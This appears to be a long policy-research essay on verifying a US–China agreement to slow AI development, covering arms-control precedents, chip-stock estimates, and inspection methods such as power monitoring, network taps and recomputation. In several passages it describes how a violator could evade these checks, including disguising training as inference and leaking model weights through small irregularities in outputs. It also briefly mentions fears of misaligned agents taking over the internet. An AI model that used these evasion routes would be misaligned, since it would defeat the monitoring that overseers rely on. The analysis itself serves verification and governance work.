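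The convention is much weaker evidence that the honest party lost by signing. The United States had given up its biological weapons before the treaty existed and would probably not have rebuilt them without it. It still had its nuclear arsenal, and the Soviet Union never found a use for its own biological weapons that changed the balance between the two countries. If the United States had refused to sign in 1972, it would have faced much the same Soviet programme.

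A defender of the strong version could answer that this was luck. If biological weapons had proved decisive, the United States would have discovered in 1989 that it was sixteen years behind. This reply is fair, and it is why the case worries people who think AI is decisive. It also makes the argument depend on how much a party gains by cheating undetected, and facts about the convention can't settle that for AI.

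The treaty still made a difference. Once Pasechnik had talked, the Soviet government stood exposed as having broken its own agreement when it badly wanted Western help, and the treaty gave Britain and the United States a legal basis for demanding to see the sites. Without the convention, Biopreparat would have been an unpleasant secret but not a breach. An agreement nobody can verify still makes exposure more damaging to a violator, and defectors, accidents and leaks sometimes expose violations.

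Members of the convention later tried to add inspections. They negotiated a protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. The lack of inspections had hurt the United States most, but it preferred to keep the treaty without them rather than accept the protocol. American officials said that the protocol would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put military and commercial secrets at risk.

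### The reciprocal withdrawals of 1991

A large reduction in nuclear weapons also took place without verification. On 27 September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles, about 2,000 weapons in all. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, from its surface ships and attack submarines. He invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, and Yeltsin extended them in January 1992. There was no treaty, and neither side had the right to inspect the other.

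By July 1992 the United States had finished bringing its ground-launched and naval tactical nuclear weapons home, and the Soviet and then Russian military had withdrawn its own from the other republics. Outside estimates put the Soviet stock of tactical warheads at 15,000 or more in 1991, and Russia's at 1,000 to 2,000 today. Some of the decline would have happened anyway, because the warheads were ageing and Russia was short of money.

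The argument's premises were mostly false in this case. A cheater would have gained almost nothing by hiding a few hundred nuclear artillery shells while both sides had thousands of long-range warheads. Both governments also wanted to get rid of the weapons. A month before Bush's speech, hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev, and officials in Washington and Moscow feared losing control of small nuclear weapons scattered across the disintegrating Soviet Union. Bush's measures would have been worthwhile for the United States even if Gorbachev had done nothing.

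If the two countries had insisted on verification, they would probably have reached no arrangement at all. Inspectors would have had to enter storage bunkers to count tactical warheads, and neither country had allowed that. The START treaty on long-range weapons, signed that July, had taken nine years to negotiate. Bush's staff prepared his initiative in about three weeks, according to Susan Koch's history, *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (2012), and the Soviet Union ceased to exist three months after the speech.

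But the lack of verification mattered once the two sides' interests diverged. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not entirely fulfilled its promises, and Russia's foreign ministry replied that the promises had never been obligations. Nobody outside the Russian government can say how many of the withdrawn warheads it destroyed and how many it stored.

These withdrawals count against both versions of the argument. The deal did not leave the United States worse off, and it changed behaviour, because Gorbachev is unlikely to have moved so far within eight days if Bush had not gone first. Amodei expects China to slow down partly for reasons of its own, which would be a similar kind of restraint. It would also have the same weakness, because it could end when those reasons did.

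### Which premises hold for AI

**The gain from undetected cheating.** Some fear that because AI now helps to build its successors, a small secret advantage could grow into a large one. Bauschard doubts that a lead in models turns so easily into power over other countries. Someone still has to mine the minerals, build the drones and train the units that will use them, and a rival may release a better model a month later. Anthropic's paper itself describes the competition as a continuing contest without a finish line, but it also predicts that an advantage in compute will compound into a durable lead. Nobody has yet seen whether automated research makes leads grow or lets followers catch up. A government that can't tell which will happen may reasonably plan for the worse case. Panda and McKeon observe that governments find worst-case scenarios harder to set aside as the stakes rise.

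The size of the existing lead also matters. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to half speed, while Chinese companies secretly continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts a year. A 24-month lead would last four years. Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead therefore makes some sense, since a lead lets a country survive cheating it hasn't noticed. China has no lead, so if it slowed down and the United States cheated, it would fall further behind from the first day. On this reasoning, China needs verification more than the United States does, although the American debate is mostly about Chinese cheating.

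A party might be able to hide forbidden AI work because it uses the same equipment as permitted work, which is also what made Biopreparat possible. The Patriot Post gives this overlap as a reason not to compare AI with nuclear arms control, since a warhead has only one purpose. But a large training run is harder to hide than a bioweapons fermenter, because it needs a great many chips and a lot of electricity, while a fermenter fits in an ordinary factory.

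Anthropic's paper describes Chinese companies smuggling chips and renting forbidden ones abroad. This shows that they are willing to evade American rules, but it is poor evidence of whether China would cheat on an agreement it had made, because China never agreed to those rules.

AI differs importantly from earlier weapons because its developers may fear what they are building. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the internet. A state that shared this worry would run the same risk, or perhaps a greater one, in its secret project, because it could not use outside evaluators or admit to accidents.

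In the earlier illustration, undetected cheating was worth 150 to a state and compliance was worth 100. If a secret project might also end in a catastrophe worth −1,000, and compliance carried no such risk, cheating and compliance would be equally attractive at a 4.3% chance of catastrophe. A state that believed the risk was higher would comply even if it were certain that nobody would catch it cheating. If an undetected lead were worth 1,000 to the state, the break-even chance would rise to 45%.

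Fear of this kind could make a deal hold without inspectors, but only if both governments felt it, and neither has said that it does. Trump calls the danger a hoax. According to Anthropic's paper, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. Sverdlovsk is also discouraging, because Soviet leaders learned there in 1979 that their secret programme could kill their own citizens, and they carried on with it. But that accident was local, and they could reasonably expect the next one to be local too. Leaders who expected a failure to be worldwide would have a much stronger reason to stop.

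An honest party looks more likely to lose by signing an AI agreement than the United States was in 1972 or 1991, when it gave up weapons it did not much want and kept the ones it relied on. A broad limit on AI development would hold back the technology that each side thinks decisive. The more open country might also find it harder to abandon the limit quietly. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October poll in which 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast. An American president who suspected China of cheating but could not prove it would have to persuade those voters to support speeding up again.

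The loss is smaller if the deal is short, or covers only something that neither side needs in order to compete, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. A government would gain nothing in the race by breaking that ban, and its own people could be among the victims. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, asked states to give up weapons that they controlled and could aim at someone else.

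## What a rival can see of AI development without being let in

A state that broke a limit on AI development would have to obtain chips, supply them with power and cooling, and employ people who know how to use them. Its rival can look for signs of all this without anyone's permission. Most of the public evidence comes from research institutes, newsletters and journalists, who work with company accounts, customs data, court filings and commercial satellite images. Intelligence services have all of that plus informants, intercepted messages and better satellites, so a government probably knows more than is in the public estimates, though outsiders can't tell how much more.

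### Chips and their buyers

Few companies make AI chips, so the supply chain is a good place to look. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips through the supply chain rather than relying on finding secret data centres. Scher and Thiergart think such sites may be hard to detect, and they expect developers to get better at training one model across many sites.

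Analysts add up different chips in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One Nvidia B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s and one Huawei Ascend 910C as about 0.76. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates sales mainly from company accounts and media reports. Listed companies report every quarter, so outsiders may learn of a sale before the chips are running. But chip companies rarely disclose exact numbers, and the top of a typical 90% interval in the database is about twice the bottom.

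Chips that a country makes for itself are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The main constraint is high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, looked only at processors and estimated that SMIC, Huawei's manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon inside the chips) a year if it gave them all its advanced capacity. Both estimates could be right, because a die is of little use without memory. But a country that solved its memory shortage could add chips much faster than its past output suggests, and a rival worried about breakout would have to allow for that.

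In spring 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese companies could use. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

| How China gets the chips | Median, in H100 equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Domestic production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
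| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote use of chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

The estimate is firmest for legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. For smuggling, analysts depend on cases that become public. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) adds up the public allegations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, and assumes that 10% to 80% of smuggling was detected. Combining this with evidence from sellers inside China gives a median estimate of 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

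One new case can change such an estimate substantially. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with smuggling AI servers to China. ChinaTalk had estimated that 240,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled in 2025, and it raised the figure to 312,000 after the news. The indictment describes servers that reached China in April and May 2025, about ten months before the public learned of them.

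*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) describes how hard it was for Nvidia to find its own chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents chips to Chinese customers, reportedly imported at least 136,000 of them between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company, it found about 86,000, which left more than a third unaccounted for. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

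Customs records can reveal a route without showing where the chips ended up. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian figures for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion leaving for China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced diverted chips through six months of government records. It counted only chips that the documents mention explicitly, and says its findings almost certainly understate the total.

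### What a small error could hide

Suppose a country has chips equal to 2 million H100s and its rival knows the total to within 5%. The equivalent of 100,000 H100s could then go unnoticed. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second each, they would perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and finish 10²⁶ operations, roughly the size of the hypothetical training run described earlier, in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.

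The table repeats the calculation with current figures. Epoch AI estimates that the industry had sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s worldwide by the end of 2025, and customs records suggest that 72% of them went to the United States. That puts the American stock at roughly 14.4 million.

| Stock, in H100 equivalents | Error | Chips that could be missing | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
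|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 5% | 100,000 | 29 days | 290 days |
| 2.8 million (China) | 5% | 140,000 | 21 days | 207 days |
| 14.4 million (United States) | 5% | 720,000 | 4 days | 40 days |
| 2.8 million (China) | top of ChinaTalk's range | 2 million | 35 hours | 14 days |

Nobody outside China knows its chip stock to within 5%, so the bottom row is closer to the present state of public knowledge. That row exaggerates what a cheater could do, because it assumes that all the missing chips work together at the H100's usual efficiency, even though more than a third of China's estimated total is in other countries. But a real violator could be ten times slower than that row implies and still finish 10²⁶ operations in about two weeks.

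An equal percentage error also favours the country with more chips. If both governments knew each other's stock to within 5%, the United States could hide five times as many chips as China. A deal would therefore have to set the permitted error as a number of chips, and China would need to count American chips far more precisely, in percentage terms, than the United States would need to count Chinese ones. Without a cap, the problem gets worse every year. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

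Even a perfect count of a rival's chips would not show what they are being used for. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, about a quarter of those in operation worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs. A state could break a limit on training by moving chips from other work, even if its rival had counted those chips correctly. Detecting this would probably require checks inside the data centres.

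### Power, cooling and buildings

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat is usually outdoors. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) identified the cooling units at a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from commercial satellite images, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the power available for computers. Four buildings could support 286 megawatts. Nearly identical buildings in another part of the site had far fewer cooling towers, so they probably don't hold powerful AI chips.

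The images also show whether a building is running. Cottier and Bye looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for the coloured "ghosts" that appear around fans when the blades are moving. They concluded that three of the four buildings were in use.

Cooling equipment doesn't show which chips a site contains, so Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after sale. They estimate that the site has 81,000 H100 equivalents, about 7% as many as the largest American data centre, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

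Construction is visible long before a building starts operating. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025, twenty months later. Another building was a shell in February 2025 and was operating by August 2026. If a violation required a new site of this size, a rival that knew where to look would have a good chance of seeing it in time. Analysts are less certain when a building started operating, because they can only place the date between two images. One Horinger building did not seem to be fully operational on 5 March 2026 and was running by 12 May.

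Power can also serve as a check on other evidence. Grunewald notes that a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers in the Supermicro case. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity. All of Thailand has only a few hundred, so the servers are unlikely to have stayed there.

Public analysts do not track the sites that hold most of the world's AI chips. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reports that Epoch AI's directory covered more than 60 very large sites in July 2026, which together held about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Three of the top 60 were in China. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat Epoch AI's data on Chinese systems as a lower bound.

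Small sites are harder to monitor. Scher and Thiergart warn that as developers learn to train across many locations, groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run. Monitors might then have to watch even modest data centres, many of which look like ordinary commercial buildings from above.

### Published models, papers and staff

Chips and buildings indicate how much a developer could do, but anyone can test a published model on the day of release to see what the developer has done. Recorded Future (2025), a private intelligence company, used test results and expert opinion to judge that Chinese models were three to six months behind American ones. Such comparisons leave out whatever companies have not released, and they are possible only after a training run has finished, when it is too late to stop it.

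Papers sometimes give the inputs to training. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek wrote that it had trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each, on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. An outsider can use the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token to estimate that this took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. But these figures come from the company itself, and a government that was breaking an agreement would not publish them. Leading American developers mostly stopped disclosing such details years ago, so Chinese analysts learn less this way than their American counterparts.

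A rival can also learn something when researchers stop publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on nuclear fission had vanished from Western journals, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be building a bomb. He was right, but an AI researcher who stops publishing today may only have joined a company with a stricter publication policy.

Job advertisements and author lists on research papers show what skills a company is gathering, sometimes well before it has results. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of researchers named on five DeepSeek papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Such evidence helps in judging whether a country depends on foreign training, but it is almost useless for judging compliance, because the same people can do permitted and forbidden work.

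### Informants and intercepted messages

People inside a project can report what satellites can't see, including the purpose of a training run and the methods behind it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective for a wide range of claims. A large secret project also needs many employees, any of whom might talk, but nobody can predict when one will. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people, yet Western governments didn't learn its scale until a defector revealed it in 1989.

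Insiders can also be mistaken or boastful, so analysts have to compare what they say with other evidence. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* uses technical papers, company disclosures and supply-chain data to test what DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says in a leaked transcript about Huawei's systems and his company's computing resources.

Intercepted messages could in principle reveal chip orders, work schedules or instructions to hide something from inspectors, even while a violation was under way. Governments rarely disclose what they intercept, so the public record doesn't show how often this works against AI developers. A government that used intercepted messages to accuse a rival might also reveal how it got them.

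### How better algorithms weaken a compute limit

A cap on the size of training runs becomes less restrictive as developers find ways to reach the same capability with fewer operations. If efficiency triples every year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations takes a ninth as many two years later, or about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The 100,000 missing chips in the first example would then reach that result in about three days instead of 29.

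Tripling is close to the best-known measurement. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 200 test results from models published between 2012 and 2023 and found that the compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The table applies those rates to a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

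| Halving time | Efficiency gain per year | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed to finish in 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 30,000 |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 12,500 |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | 3,600 |

At the middle rate, a rival that could initially tolerate a 5% error in its count of the other side's chips would have to cut that error to about 0.6% within two years, and few traces improve that fast.

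These figures may overstate how much a violator's small secret project would gain from better algorithms. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested important innovations one by one in small training runs. Those innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, although earlier work had implied a gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. Much of the difference came from methods whose advantage grows with compute, above all the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A violator with few chips would therefore benefit less from new methods than a large developer.

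Some gains in capability hardly show up in a measure of training. A developer can let a finished model work longer on each question, which uses more compute but requires no further training. It can also train the model on its own best answers, which is largely how DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1. By the company's account, the main work took 512 chips less than two weeks, about a twentieth of the chip time it had used for V3, the model R1 was built on.

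Copying from a rival's model takes even less computing power. DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025, also trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced largely with R1. One of them, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. A state that copied a foreign model this way would gain more capability than a rival could infer from its chips and power use. The original model's developer might notice unusual requests from a customer, but it would have no record of them if the state could freely download the model's weights and run the model itself.

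### How good the estimates have been

The best-known surprise so far came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that hid fairly little of its work. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which matched OpenAI's o1 on several tests of mathematics and programming, only four months after OpenAI had first released a model of that kind. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day. But DeepSeek had offered a preview of R1 in November and described its V3 model in detail in December, so anyone still surprised in late January had missed or discounted public evidence.

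Hardware estimates have missed too. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Cottier and Bye use sales estimates of 907,000 Ascend 910C and 600,000 Ascend 910B chips from early 2024 to the end of March 2026. The figures cover different periods and may not count the same chips, since Huawei also had a stockpile of dies made in Taiwan. Kessler may have been right about the output of Chinese factories, but a government that used his number to judge how many chips China was gaining would probably have greatly underestimated the total.

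In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged that chip smuggling was still fairly limited and correctly predicted that it would grow. Later estimates of its size roughly agree, but their agreement is weaker support because they are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the think tank's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method.

ChinaTalk's companion article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, made a second estimate of China's total stock from the demand side, based on how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models. It also came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, and the two analysts did not compare numbers until they had finished. The article still warns that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happened to cancel out, and there is no public count to check them against.

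## What checks inside data centres could add

Inspectors need the host's cooperation to find out what a rival's chips are doing, and they would normally start from a declaration. Suppose a government declares that a data centre holds 40,000 chips, that it runs only approved models, and that no training run there exceeds the agreed limit. Inspectors can count the chips. To test the other two claims, they have to establish that the chips did the declared work and, which is harder, that they did nothing else.

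Scher and Thiergart organised their report around three verification goals: locating chips, confirming that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirming that the model a host submits for testing is the one it uses. They assume the violator is a state that has the best hackers in the world and is willing to spend billions on evasion. Verification should ideally make a forbidden training run take at least a hundred times as long as it otherwise would.

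| Check | What goes in | What comes out | What inspectors must trust | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | The host's register and a visit | Whether declared chips are there | That the register is complete | Usable now |
| Seals and cameras | Sealed equipment, video | Signs that someone moved or opened something | That the host can't fake them | Usable now, but beatable |
| Signed records | Messages signed by a key in the chip | The chip's location or the program it ran | The chip's maker and the secrecy of the key | Partly available, probably insecure |
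| Power measurement | Readings from the inspectors' meter | Whether the work looks like training | The meter and any reference recordings | Tests on single chips, simulations of whole sites |
| Network taps | Traffic in and out of the site | Fingerprints of the traffic | That data has no other way out | Detailed designs |
| Recomputation | A sample of declared work | A match or a mismatch | The computers that rerun it | Tests on small and medium models |
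| Memory wipes | Data that fills the memory | Evidence that nothing else is stored | That answers don't come from another device | Early tests |

### Counting chips and keeping them in place

In a physical inspection, the host gives inspectors a register of its chips, with serial numbers and locations, and the inspectors visit to look for a random sample of them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates this method as usable today. But it takes a lot of labour, and nobody is watching between visits.

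Cameras and seals can partly fill that gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests cameras like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The cameras would show signs of any tampering, and inspectors would examine them on their visits. The IAEA also compares buildings with their design documents, which at a data centre could reveal a hidden room of undeclared chips.

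A seal shows that someone has opened a cabinet, but it doesn't stop them, and a capable state may learn to open the cabinet without leaving a trace. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon make equipment that such a state can't tamper with. The proposed system therefore relies on continuous monitoring of who enters the building and which devices they touch.

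Counting can show that chips have left a declared site, but it can't find chips that the host never registered. To find those, inspectors would have to track the supply chain. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced chips, so new chips are comparatively easy to follow. The millions already in use are harder to trace because, as far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has kept a central record of them.

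### Records signed by the chips

Some AI chips, including Nvidia's H100, contain a secret key that they can use to sign messages. A chip could sign a record of the program it ran. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer means the chip is near the server.

Such records would save inspectors many visits, but anyone who extracted the key could pass another device off as the chip. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips are probably not secure against a state and better ones are at least two years away. A somewhat faster option is to put a separate secure processor beside each existing chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone opens it. They estimate that this would take one to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability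 as a Data Center Security Property* describes today's signing features as a patchwork that could be extended to cover a whole data centre.

Both governments would still have to trust the same processor. Cankaya thinks researchers should stop trying to make such shared trust possible. A saboteur can plant a flaw by changing the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding any circuits, and the flaw is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya would instead have each side use its own equipment and compare the results.

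### Measuring power

A chip draws power in a different pattern when it trains a model than when it answers questions. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports recognising training with about 98% accuracy from the chips' own sensor readings, although detection fell to 43% for the disguise that was hardest to detect. The host's software reads those sensors, so a dishonest host could also invent the readings or replay old ones.

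Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem with a probe that inspectors would own. They clamped it around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not been trained on. Training was easiest to recognise while the program was updating the model's parameters.

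They then disguised training as inference in four ways, each time testing a classifier that had learned only from the other disguises. It caught at least 99% of the training in three cases. It caught the fourth disguise, which mixes updates to a few parameters with ordinary inference, 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power during an update raised that rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

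A classifier like this has to learn from examples of cheating, and a state may invent a disguise that is not among them. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead recorded a chip doing its permitted work and flagged anything that looked different. On one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference on the test day, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

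At that rate, a site with 40,000 chips would produce about 4,500 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on a single alarm. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run should set off thousands of probes together. But Kimpson tested only one chip, running a model with 168 million parameters.

The host could also corrupt the reference recordings by secretly training a model while the inspectors make them. In one test, Kimpson added 18 windows of training to 340 honest ones. The detector then missed one of the disguised training runs completely and raised no extra alarms that might have warned the inspectors.

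A single meter on a building's power supply would need much less access than a probe on every chip. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between computing and exchanging results, so the whole site's power use rises and falls. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a detector that follows this rhythm even as it speeds up and slows down. It caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

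Of the eight disguises tested, only extreme variation in the amount of work per step defeated the detector. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small experiments, training this way took 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same result. On the same chips, the hypothetical twelve-week run described earlier would last 23 to 44 weeks, giving inspectors more time to act.

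These results are promising, but the power data came from a simulation. The detector also responds to any load with a similar rhythm, so it could mistake other work for training.

### Recording network traffic

Inspectors can check what a host did months ago only if the host can't rewrite its records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. Each tap computes a hash of the data that passes through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that anyone with the data can recompute, but that nobody can turn back into the data. The inspectors receive only the hashes. If they later ask for the data behind one, the host has to produce exactly what went through the cable.

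Neither side needs to trust the other's electronics, because simple glass splitters send the same light signal to both sides. Each can then use its own equipment to confirm that the device is sending the correct hashes and nothing else.

Taps can't detect training that stays inside the building. They are meant to stop the host from getting the finished model out. Even so, a host could hide a little information in tiny irregularities in a model's answers. If inspectors rerun the answers to look for this, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token can still escape. For a site with 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to

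200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits a second,

enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) gives a far more reassuring figure of over 200 days for a model of the same size. Both estimates put the leak at about 0.5% of the output, but this one assumes much less traffic, only about a terabyte a day. A busy site is therefore much harder to secure, unless the host can make its answers exactly reproducible, which would remove the irregularities.

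A radio transmitter or a disk in someone's pocket would bypass the taps, so this check also depends on guards and searches. Cankaya and colleagues had not yet built the device. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 billion. They point out that commercial equipment already does similar jobs at high speed.

Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder measure, in which inspectors would let groups of 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but sharply limit each group's connection to everything else. The chips could still serve customers, because answers to users are mostly text and take little data to send. They could not efficiently join a large training run, which requires chips to exchange a great deal of data. The measure would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the host's code,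 though it would become less effective if developers learned to train over slow connections.

### Running declared work again

Once inspectors have the hashes, they can choose some of the declared work at random and check it by rerunning it. In Cankaya's design, the host feeds the matching data, along with the model and its settings, into an isolated group of computers inside its own data centre. The host, the inspectors and a third party each have a set of computers there that they trust. Each set reruns the work, and the three compare results. The machines that do the heavy computing never receive the answer the host claimed, so a compromised machine can't copy it.

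If everything matches, the inspectors learn only that the sampled records passed. A host that can't produce the data fails the check. A mismatch leads to an investigation, because a technical fault could have caused it. A match shows that the host used the model it declared, but not that the model deserved approval. That depends on the tests used to approve it, and Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is at an early stage.

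Inspectors can't afford to rerun everything. If a share f of the declared work is false and they rerun n random pieces, the chance that they catch at least one false piece is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 1% and n at 300, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Rarer lies require larger samples. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks would catch false reporting of 0.1% with 96% probability. The required sample doesn't grow with the total amount of work, so the method is practical for very large sites.

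Suppose a country with 2.8 million declared H100s used 40,000 of them for the hypothetical twelve-week training run and reported the work as inference. The false reports would cover 1.4% of its chips. If inspectors reran 300 pieces of reported work a week from across the country, they would have a 99% chance of exposing the run in its first week. If the country used only 4,000 chips, the weekly chance would fall to 35%, but the run would take more than two years, and the inspectors would have a 99% chance of exposing it within ten weeks.

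These figures assume that the host has declared all its chips. If the forbidden run takes place in an undeclared data centre, f is zero, and inspectors could rerun every piece of declared work without finding anything. The figures also assume that the host can't predict the sample or change its records afterwards. Each piece must represent the same amount of chip time, or the host could hide a large run behind a single entry.

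The formula also assumes that reruns always expose a false piece and never fail an honest one. If reruns exposed only half the false pieces, inspectors would need about twice the sample. Failures of honest pieces could be a bigger problem. If 1% of honest pieces failed, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, the same as the chance of catching a host that had lied about 1% of its work. Even at a failure rate of 0.01%, weekly samples of 300 would produce one or two false alarms a year.

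Accidental mismatches happen because computers round numbers, so the order of the calculations can slightly change the result. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one language model produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs on the same input, although it was set to always choose the most likely next token. The paper's own method is for the usual case, in which a model chooses tokens partly at random. The host and the inspectors share the number that generates those random choices, so a rerun nearly matches the original. The inspectors then look for differences that persist across many outputs.

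*How a bug of AI hardware may become a feature for AI governance* reports more encouraging results from dozens of setups. In nearly all cases the answers were identical to the last bit when the settings stayed fixed, and changing the setup altered them in consistent ways. A host that logged its exact hardware and software settings would therefore give inspectors a much better chance of reproducing its work.

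Training needs a different check, because two honest runs that start from different random values produce different models. *SciCheck* (2026) explains that inspectors can't verify a run by redoing all of it, but they can repeat a few steps from a saved state, using the recorded data. The result should match the original apart from rounding. *OVIG* (2026) warns that exact agreement is hard to get across different types of chip.

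In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) tested a system of this kind on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. It records a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and replays a random selection of the updates. For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training at most 19% slower and used up to 11% more memory. They designed the system to help researchers check each other's published work. To keep it fast, they rely on a disguised program on the trainer's own machine and assume that the trainer can't forge its behaviour. That assumption may be reasonable when the trainer is a university laboratory, but it is risky when the trainer is a hostile government.

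A cryptographic proof could eventually let inspectors check a result without rerunning the model. *Sable* (2026) describes software that proves on a single GPU that a language model computed its output exactly. But for a model whose weights occupy about 33 gibibytes, a proof covering 16,384 tokens takes 72 gibibytes of GPU memory and 174 gibibytes of the host computer's memory. Such proofs are even less practical for training. Liu and Sharma consider existing methods usually too slow to use.

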